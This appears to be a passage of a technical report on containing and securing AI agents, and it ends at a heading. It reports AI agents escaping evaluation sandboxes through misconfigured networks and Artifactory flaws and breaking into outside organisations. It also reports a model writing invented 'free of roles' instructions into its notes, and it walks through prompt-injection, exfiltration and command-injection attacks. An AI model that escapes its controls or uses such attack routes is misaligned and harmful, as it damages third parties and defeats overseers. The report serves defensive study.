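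According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic and its testing partner had different beliefs about whether the test environment was connected to the internet, and apparently nobody checked in time. Because it was connected, the models didn't need to find a flaw in a proxy or package service to get out.

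The OpenAI tests that Irregular ran had the same kind of fault. Telling the models they were offline may have made the problem worse, because a model told it is in a closed exercise has less reason to treat a real website as off limits.

A short check before each run would probably have prevented both misconfigurations, whereas a stronger hypervisor or a better proxy would not have. In this check, a program inside the sandbox tries to reach a known outside server, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The company and its contractor would then have a test result to agree on instead of a description. The check should also cover name lookups, and somebody should repeat it during the run, because settings change.

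OpenAI's environment would have passed a check for direct connections in July, because it blocked them. Finding the Artifactory problem required listing every service the sandbox could reach, and then everything those services could reach in turn. Both checks are needed, but a company that learns only from its own incident might adopt just one.

### OpenAI's offline environment

After July, OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes an "offline world", a large, indexed collection of stored web pages that agents can search and browse.

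Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents keep their browsers, tools for operating a computer and environments for running code, but without access to the live internet. They can communicate only with other authorised agents. The rule covers training and most evaluation. A stored page can't accept a booking or return a new search result, so agents also need imitations of some sites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) mentions simulated online environments alongside stored pages.

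OpenAI's offline world already existed when a model escaped from it on 20 September through misconfigured name lookups, according to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. Some press reports instead present the offline world as a response to that escape. OpenAI paused training, strengthened the environment and resumed on 1 October. The agents no longer needed the live web because they had stored pages, but the surrounding network still had to keep them off it.

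OpenAI now describes three layers of enforcement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes and virtual machines isolate the code, and network and cloud barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company's requirement that the boundary hold even when agents make sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it. This is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, and it is much harder to meet than a requirement to block accidental access.

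The environment still has some outside connections because running and monitoring experiments requires them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. These are shared services too, so they could become a way out just as Artifactory did. They are also hard to remove because without logging, for example, the people running an experiment couldn't see what the agents were doing.

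A complete physical separation, known as an air gap, would remove these connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would in effect require research teams to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he also questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. InfoCom adds that he was talking about a company making the change alone. OpenAI's design lets researchers stay at their usual desks, but somebody has to defend each remaining connection.

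Even this partial separation is expensive. In August, before it had finished the work, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. It has published no figure, so outsiders can't compare the cost with that of an air gap. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Each new environment may need content that isn't in the collection, and someone has to add it without opening a new route out.

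Stored pages also have limits as a substitute for the web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes some of them in a separate ChatGPT feature that the company sells for searching stored pages. Customers who need a particular page may have to upload it or paste in the text. The results may not include the exact time when OpenAI copied a page, so the feature isn't suitable for proving that a source was current. Missing or outdated pages may matter less for training than for customers. The bigger uncertainty is whether a model that practised on copies will behave the same way on live sites, where its actions have effects.

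OpenAI says it will keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't specified which safeguards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic started restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Companies that sell agents mostly can't do the same, because customers want an agent that reads today's email and makes real restaurant reservations.

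### Known mistakes or a limit of practice

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do. Some outside engineers think it shows at least as much about how OpenAI ran its systems. If OpenAI broke well-known rules, other companies could avoid the same result by following them carefully, but if the agents got out even though OpenAI followed those rules, other companies will need additional protections.

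Green points out that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only when the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and it then rebuilt Artifactory without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

OpenAI's technical report supports most of this, including that agents used a recent, public kernel flaw on 19 July to take over the machine running Artifactory. But the Hugging Face break-in had ended on 13 July, so fixing the kernel would have protected OpenAI's own systems without preventing that break-in. The missed warnings are the more serious criticism, because stopping the tests in late May or June would have prevented the break-in.

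Some of the design choices also went against old advice. Least privilege would have given each workload its own credential, with permission to read packages and nothing more. The same principle applies to Artifactory itself. By OpenAI's timeline, agents could use it to contact arbitrary outside servers, so apparently no firewall limited it to the registries it copied from. Such a rule wouldn't have fixed the flaws in Artifactory, but it would have left the agents with a few package registries instead of the whole internet. (They might still have leaked data through a registry that accepts uploads.)

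OpenAI was familiar with this kind of control and listed egress controls among its basic defences in *Strengthening cyber resilience*. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI required approval for external connections from its own computers to guard against espionage. Yet untrusted agents could reach a service that OpenAI had given much wider network access.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product, that its developer didn't know about. No company can install an update for a flaw that nobody has found, which is the first reason to see the escape as a limit of practice. GitLab adds that the agents broke into Artifactory within roughly the first half hour of the test, without source code to study, because the product's code isn't public.

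That half hour makes the agents look faster than they were. GitLab published its article on 12 August, two weeks before OpenAI's full report. The report shows that agents had been probing Artifactory since May, and that OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the July activity while the message board and the way out were open. OpenAI's slow response therefore gave the agents weeks to learn. Their speed was partly a result of these lapses, so it is weak evidence that good practice would have failed too.

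Better evidence comes from after the incident, when OpenAI was trying hard to close every route. By then it had fewer connections and the warnings weren't missed, but Business Standard reports that OpenAI's own testing agents still found vulnerabilities in almost every service it had kept, each giving some limited form of internet access. OpenAI has since patched the services and tightened the network rules around them.

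Incentives complicate the dispute, because a company looks better if an incident shows capable models than if it shows poor maintenance. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was a publicity exercise first and an admission of fault second. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's August report contains most of the evidence against the company, including the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. It is more self-critical than a publicity exercise would need to be, although OpenAI still chose what to include.

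OpenAI's own account partly supports both sides. The company admits that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident, and it maintains that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as important as ever. It also concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and in November it wrote that highly capable models need more than sandboxing. The anonymous engineer took a similar position in September, arguing that sandboxing is harder than critics on social media assume but still tractable.

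The evidence of lapses is stronger for the July incident. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by acting on a warning it already had, and a firewall rule around Artifactory would at least have made the attack much harder. The later findings suggest that even a company that avoids those mistakes should expect some of its permitted services to fail. An engineer can plan for that by working out, before any agent runs, what an attacker could reach after taking over each service, which for Artifactory in May would have been the whole internet.

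## Handling inputs that may carry instructions

Sandbox and network limits reduce what a hijacked agent can do. Input handling is meant to prevent the hijacking by controlling how outside text affects the program that reads it. Ordinary software has reliable ways to do this, but only some of them work for language models.

### Checking an input's form and its author

A program that takes a date as input should accept "2026-11-18" and reject anything that isn't a date. Advocates of language-theoretic security want programmers to write a precise description, called a grammar, of what counts as valid for every kind of input. The program then checks the whole input against the grammar before doing anything else, and rejects whatever doesn't fit instead of guessing what the sender meant.

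Many programs scatter small checks through their code instead of checking the whole input first, so they may act on the first half of a message before discovering that the second half is malformed. Two programs may also interpret the same malformed message differently, so a filter may approve one meaning while the program behind it acts on another. Strict checking requires a simple grammar, because if an input format is as expressive as a programming language, no checker can determine in every case what an input will do.

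A strict grammar wouldn't have prevented the start-up flaws in Claude Code, which read a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, if a developer opened a stranger's project to review a proposed change, the commands in its hooks would run. The settings file was valid, because hooks are a legitimate feature, but Claude Code failed to establish whether the file's author had any right to configure the developer's software.

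Reading the settings only after the user answers fixed these flaws, and it also keeps hostile files away from the code that parses them. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer like requests from the internet. A stranger may have written these inputs, even though they feel safe because they are local. The user's answer is still a weak check, since she may accept the folder without looking at its settings.

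### How a database keeps data out of commands

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website lets staff look up a customer's invoices by typing a name into a form. For a customer called Smith, the website sends this command:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'Smith'
```

If the programmer builds the command by joining the typed name to the fixed text around it, the name O'Brien produces an error message. The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. In an attack called SQL injection, someone deliberately types text whose leftover part is a valid command, and can then read or change other customers' records.

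A parameterised query leaves a gap where the name will go:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?
```

The database reads the command first, without the name, and works out its whole structure, including which table to search and what to compare. The name arrives afterwards, so whatever it contains, the database only compares it with the names in the table. O'Brien's invoices also come up correctly.

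SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. It can be rare and still rank second in MITRE's ranking, which counts published flaws rather than the share of websites affected.

### Why a language model has no equivalent

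A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one long sequence, and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score a CV. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it. The developer can't set the structure of the command before the CV arrives, because the model works out what to do from the same text that contains the CV.

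For this reason he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and prefers not to call prompt injection a form of code injection. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. He argues that with a model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, so a model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. This is an expert's judgement, and he says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly.

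Models are trained to respect markers showing which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, but these markers do not appear to be a dependable boundary. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison describes, found that models judged who was speaking partly by the style of the text, which an attacker can easily choose. When the researchers reworded their attacks so that they no longer imitated the expected style, average success fell from 61% to 10%, although both versions would have meant the same thing to a person.

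David C recommends a simple design rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who writes to the office worker can't read her mailbox, so her agent should lose access to the mailbox while it reads the stranger's email. That would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from checking the stranger's invoice against last month's.

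A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to decide which instructions to obey, because an agent needs some of the instructions it finds, such as those in a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web browser, which runs scripts it downloads with each page. Browsers limit the risk by restricting each script according to the address it came from, and site owners can list which scripts their pages may load. Agents have no equivalent, partly because the source of an instruction is hard to establish.

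How often an agent needs to act on what it reads depends on the job. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) sorted 97 test tasks by whether the agent has to see outside content before it can choose its next action. A typical task that requires this is a request to pay the bill in an attached file. Only 5% of the office tasks required it, compared with about 43% of those involving banking or the workplace chat program Slack.

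### Making the model harder to fool

The cheapest defences leave the design of the agent alone and try to make the model more resistant. Developers can mark or encode untrusted text so that it looks different from instructions, or repeat the user's task after it. AI companies can also train a model on a hierarchy of instructions, so that it gives the developer and the user priority over anything it finds in a document. (A separate classifier can look for injected text as well.)

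Models have clearly become better at resisting prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injection tests on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against the much newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The rate was also only 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weak model that failed most of its ordinary tasks, so a low rate doesn't always mean good judgement. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because the test uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition, attackers who could adapt succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model.

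Willison reports two other encouraging results from 2026. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. In a public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant to try to get it to reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison was impressed but still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

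The arithmetic supports his caution. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, a record of no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The attempts reused 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would be. At a 0.4% success rate, an attacker who sent 100 independent messages would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one through. Sending more messages doesn't help an attacker against a parameterised query. Marking and training are worth having because they stop most attacks with few drawbacks, but they don't justify giving an agent access that would be dangerous if the agent were hijacked.

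### Separating the planner from the reader

A more ambitious approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives the text of emails or web pages. The quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. When it summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a label, such as "email summary 1", and can have the software display the summary.

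This stops an email from adding actions to the agent's plan, but the email can still influence the data the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

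Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a custom interpreter, a program that runs the plan one line at a time and keeps track of where every piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns this into a short program along these lines:

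```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?",
                                message, answer=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="We have a meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the user's words and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the email.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the email. It labels the email with its source and with a list of who may read it.
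3. On the second line, the interpreter gives the email and the question to the quarantined model, whose answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter puts the email's labels on the answer, because the answer came from the email.
4. Before running the third line, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email. The text of the reminder is trusted because it was in the program from the start. The address came from an untrusted email, so the policy allows it only if the user already trusts that address. Otherwise the interpreter asks her to approve it or refuses.

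Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tools, and the program contains no line that forwards anything. The worst it can do is return the stranger's address, which the policy should catch. The program's structure is complete before the untrusted data arrives, as with a parameterised query. But an agent can do serious harm with a wrong value, unlike a database looking up a name, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies.

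Somebody has to write those policies and keep them up to date. Willison says he has trouble thinking through such rules even after two decades in application security. If the policies are too cautious, users get frequent approval prompts and soon stop reading them.

### How many tasks still get done

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and, in the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe, 35 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send money. Each test combines a task with a goal from the same environment and plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

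At least two groups besides Peters-Gill and colleagues have run CaMeL themselves. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on the banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) compared an adapted version with a rival defence. Their comparisons differ, so the rows below measure different drawbacks.

| Test | Tasks completed in the comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
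| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 67% (CaMeL without policy checks) | 38% (with policy checks) |
| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | 61% (the rival defence) | 30% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, a separate set of industrial tasks | No defence | 21.6 points lower on average, without policy checks |

The two strongest models in the industrial test lost 13.4 points instead of 21.6, so the loss may shrink as models improve. The loss also depends on the set-up. The privileged model writes code to process a tool's results before seeing them, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of those results to every tool's description.

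CaMeL works least well on tasks where an agent finds out that it needs another step only after reading something. An ordinary agent can add the step at that point, but CaMeL can follow only the paths that were in its program from the start.

Garby and colleagues also show how much of the protection comes from each part of CaMeL. In about two-thirds of the banking tests, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan first is enough to defeat it. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL resisted 239 of 240 completed attack runs even without policy checks. With the checks, it resisted every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, down from 32. On this benchmark, the checks therefore seem to add too little protection to justify the lost tasks. They would probably matter more against attackers who knew about CaMeL and focused on changing data such as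 addresses and amounts.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Garby and colleagues mention TypeGuard, a different system with similar policies, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its checks and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks required moving data in ways that no secure policy would allow.

### FIDES and choosing the next step later

The planning model in FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. The software labels everything in the model's context as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can view the text on request, but its context then counts as untrusted and the policies block consequential actions such as payments.

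Restricting a model's answer to yes or no can avoid this problem. Suppose the user asks the agent to check her latest emails and add any meeting request to her calendar. The planning model needs to know whether there is a request before it can choose what to do. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but it is hard to fit an instruction into it, so a policy can reasonably let the agent continue. The quarantined model then extracts the time and names, and the agent adds them to the calendar without the planning model seeing them.

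Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with GPT-4o, an older model, when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the FIDES evaluation, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. None succeeded against either design with the checks on, so the checks provided the security. Hiding text in variables made the secure agent more useful, because it could read an email and still be allowed to act afterwards. It didn't do so for travel tasks, because the policies already allowed most of the travel tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1,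 a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

### What the guarantees leave out

CaMeL is designed to stop untrusted text from adding actions to the plan and to keep data from going anywhere the policies forbid, but it doesn't ensure that the results are true. An email can still cause the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary. If the program takes different actions depending on whether an email mentions a meeting, the email's author can determine which action it takes.

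The promise also doesn't cover a user who asks the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. If she tells it to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent does what she asked when it pays the attacker. CaMeL's designers put this case outside their threat model. When Garby and colleagues told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. With policy checks off, the file's author could choose the agent's actions.

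CaMeL's guarantee assumes that its interpreter labels data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. For example, a program might set a note to "not rich", then change it to "rich" if the user's secret bank balance is high. The interpreter marks the note as secret only when it runs the line that changes it, so if the balance is low, the note stays public even though it reveals that the balance is low. Computer scientists described this mistake decades ago. The interpreter also treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had joined it into a longer string, the same careless joining that causes SQL injection.

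To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a small programming language of their own. They used a computer to check a mathematical proof that the language's interpreter tracks data correctly. With GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. It does better partly because its plan can mark untrusted data as acceptable. These exceptions are explicit, so a reviewer can find every one in the plan. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and in both the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed. The proof doesn't help when the plan accepts data it shouldn't.

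Two other successors address different limits. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the privileged model's program before it runs. The software can verify, for example, that no path through the program disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If it finds such a path, it describes the path to the model, which can then repair the plan. Because the software simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports that this increases the text that models process 1.88-fold, compared with 29.6-fold for an adapted FIDES, which consults its planning model again at every step. In both of the paper's attacks on its extra defences, false information on the screen still deceived the agent.

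### Text that gains trust as it moves

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. They asked a coordinating agent to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator correctly treated this text as untrusted but included it in its request to a third agent, which took the whole request as its user's instructions. The third agent sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

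The fix resembles a parameterised query in that each request between agents separates instructions from data. The interpreter blocks a request if anything in the instruction part came from a tool, and the data part never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. Individually protected agents had let through 0.2% of attacks on average, and the new version let through none. It reduced task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. It covers only systems in which a main agent delegates to others, not those in which agents share a memory or message one another freely.

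An agent's own notes can gain trust in the same way. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in an agent's memory comes back every time the agent starts. The model may even write such instructions itself. Willison relays a report from OpenAI about a model in training that had to summarise its work to free up space. It added invented instructions to the summary, saying it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour in that run and says this was extremely rare, but software that automatically trusts an agent's notes would have let those instructions through.

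### Narrower agents and narrower rules

The same problem is easier if the agent does less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. For example, an agent that only sorts incoming email into five folders needs no way to send anything, so an injected instruction can at worst put a message in the wrong folder. The office worker would need a different agent for her chart, because this one can only sort email.

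Some products enforce similar rules on a single tool. Willison explains that Claude's web-reading tool could originally open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already opened. This kept injected instructions from making the agent open a made-up address containing the user's data. But the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a site could still learn personal details from which links the agent chose. Anthropic said it had already found this gap, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. The rule depends only on where an address came from, so no model has to judge whether it looks suspicious.

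OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers, and its head of security says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it removes some functions.

### When the instruction comes from the user

CaMeL and FIDES both trust what the user types, but a user may paste in instructions written by a stranger. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had received what looked like a colleague's email asking for a favour, with a prompt ready to paste. Once pasted, the stranger's instructions reached Claude Code as the employee's own, much as the text in the applicant database became an instruction when the coordinator passed it on. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script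 would have done the same.

Better input handling wouldn't have settled whether the AI should obey the instruction. A grammar wouldn't reject an ordinary request in English, and a model trained to rank instructions is supposed to rank the user's highly. CaMeL's privileged model would have received the whole prompt as trusted and could have written the upload into its program. That wouldn't have violated CaMeL's guarantee about the plan, since only the user's words had shaped the plan. A policy that credentials must never leave the computer could still have blocked the upload, because it would apply no matter who wrote the instruction.

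Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread that would reveal whether an agent had picked it up.

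## Handling outputs that other programs will act on

An agent's output may contain text from a stranger's email, so the next program should trust it no more than the email. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user and validating whatever it sends to other programs. Validation limits the damage when an injection gets past the input defences. It also catches accidental errors, such as an ordinary file name that can break a command.

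### Encoding by destination

Suppose the colleague's spreadsheet is named `R&D costs.csv`. The office worker's agent might put that name on a web page, in a web address, in a database query or in a command. Each destination gives different characters a special meaning, so each needs its own way of marking them as plain text.

| Destination | What special characters can do there | Safe form of the name |
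|---|---|---|
| Web page | `&` can start the code for a symbol, and `<` can start a piece of page code | `R&amp;D costs.csv` |
| Web address | `&` can end one value and start another, so the server may receive only `R` | `R%26D%20costs.csv` |
| Database query | An apostrophe can end the value early | The plain name, sent as a parameter |
| Command line | A space separates arguments, and `&` ends a command | The plain name, sent as a separate argument |

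No single encoding works everywhere. In a command, the name encoded for a web page would be even worse than the plain name, because the encoding adds a semicolon, which also ends a command. The code that passes the name on therefore has to encode it as the last step, because only that code has a fixed destination.

### A file name in a command

Before drawing the chart, the agent's software might count the lines in the spreadsheet with a small program named `wc`. The simplest way is to paste the file name into a command:

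```
wc -l R&D costs.csv
```

The shell, the program that interprets commands, takes `&` to mean "start the command so far in the background, then carry on". It runs `wc` to count the lines in a file named `R`, then tries to start a program named `D` and pass it `costs.csv`. Neither the file `R` nor the program `D` exists, so the office worker gets two error messages and no chart. If the text after the `&` had been a real command, the shell would have run it.

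The software can instead start `wc` directly, without a shell, and give it a list of arguments:

```
["wc", "-l", "R&D costs.csv"]
```

The list already shows where each argument begins and ends, so nothing now searches the name for spaces or special characters, and `wc` receives it whole. Parameterised queries work for the same reason. Quotation marks around the name would also have fixed the first version, but a name containing a quotation mark could break it again.

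Even when the arguments are separated, `wc` can still read a file name that starts with a hyphen as an option, as many programs do. Anthropic had to allow for this in Claude Code, which normally runs read-only commands without asking for permission. It asks first if some of these commands, such as `find` and `sort`, contain an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that works as an option.

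Established products still have flaws of this kind. Rashidi lists a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, which Microsoft has patched. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, a contestant won $40,000 for exploiting a single flaw in how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, neutralised special characters.

Argument separation also works only when the developer writes the command and the model supplies a value. Coding agents usually write the whole command, and chatbots that query databases may write the whole query, so there is no fixed text to separate the value from. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks such a chatbot to delete every table, and it writes a valid query that does so. Query parameters wouldn't prevent this, but running the query from a database account without permission to delete tables would.

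### What a schema check establishes

Most tools accept calls only in a set form, which a schema describes. A schema for sending email might require a recipient's address and a subject, and allow an attachment. The software can then reject a call that has no recipient or has a number in place of the subject. It would accept this one:

```
{"to": "accounts@supplier.example",
 "subject": "Q3 costs",
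 "attachment": "payroll.csv"}
```

Checking a call against its schema confirms that it has the right form, but not that the user wanted to send a payroll file to a supplier, or that the address doesn't belong to an attacker.

A schema provides more security when it leaves the model fewer choices. If the agent only answers emails, the software can fill in the original sender as the recipient and leave that field out of the tool call. An injected instruction then can't redirect the reply, though it can still change what the reply says. However, the agent also can't copy in a colleague when the user asks it to.

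Claude Code lets an administrator block a tool call because one parameter has a certain value, but not approve a call on that basis, because, Anthropic explains, one acceptable value doesn't establish that the whole call is safe. Even the blocking rules depend on how the agent writes the call. A rule that blocks a model by its short name doesn't match a call that uses the full name, and no such rule matches if the agent leaves the parameter out.

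### Rules on text and rules on effects

Claude Code's permission rules for shell commands match the text of each command against patterns. An administrator can block commands that begin with `git push` to stop the agent from publishing code, but the rule misses the command if the agent puts an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

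To make text matching more dependable, Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and checks each one. When a command uses certain programs that only start other programs, it checks the command being started. It asks the user about any command it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. This code has to predict how the shell will interpret the text, and a wrong prediction can let a forbidden command through. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

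A sandbox restricts what a command can do, regardless of how the command is worded. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the boundary even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. For example, if the sandbox has no access to the code-hosting site, `git push` fails however the agent writes it.

But rules on effects are less specific. If the user wants the agent to publish code, the sandbox has to allow connections to the site, and it may then be unable to distinguish a finished program from a stolen payroll file. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the sandbox's file rules don't apply to Claude Code's own file-reading tool, so keeping a file private also requires a permission rule. By default, sandboxed commands can also read saved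 credentials elsewhere on the computer.

Teaching slides from UT Austin describe command-blocking patterns as guardrails against accidents. This seems the right use for them. A model that carelessly writes `git push` will probably write it in the usual way, whereas an attacker can look for a form that the pattern misses.

Users can also approve an agent's actions based on their effects. The study that collected the 290 reports of agents mishandling files proposed YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots for undoing mistakes. The user can then look at what changed instead of predicting it from a command. YoloFS can't stage or undo an email or an upload, since those effects happen outside the file system.

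### When displaying an answer sends data

A chat program usually displays a model's answer as a web page. If the answer includes an image from another server, the program requests the image as soon as the answer appears. The request contains the image's full web address, which can contain other data. An injected instruction can therefore make the model put confidential data in the address, and the server's owner receives it without the user clicking anything.

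A link normally sends nothing until someone clicks it, but some programs open links automatically to show a preview. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do*, relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning that the chat services Slack and Discord do this. Developers can turn off previews for messages their agents post to Slack.

According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon fixed a leak in Amazon Q, its business assistant, by no longer displaying links. OpenAI wanted to keep outside images in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes its first measure, which was to add a check on whether each image was safe to display.

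OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, collected by a program that has no access to users' conversations. An agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. An address newly made up to contain a user's secret is almost certainly not in the index. If an address isn't in the index, the agent has to try a different site or the user gets a warning.

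OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites too weak, because a trusted site may forward visitors to an untrusted one. It also expected a strict list to produce so many warnings that people would click through them.

The index doesn't stop every leak because, as with Claude's web-reading tool, the agent's choice of pages can reveal data. Choosing one page out of a thousand can convey three digits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session, which would slow such leaks. The post also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the index check and may build features without it.

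### EchoLeak

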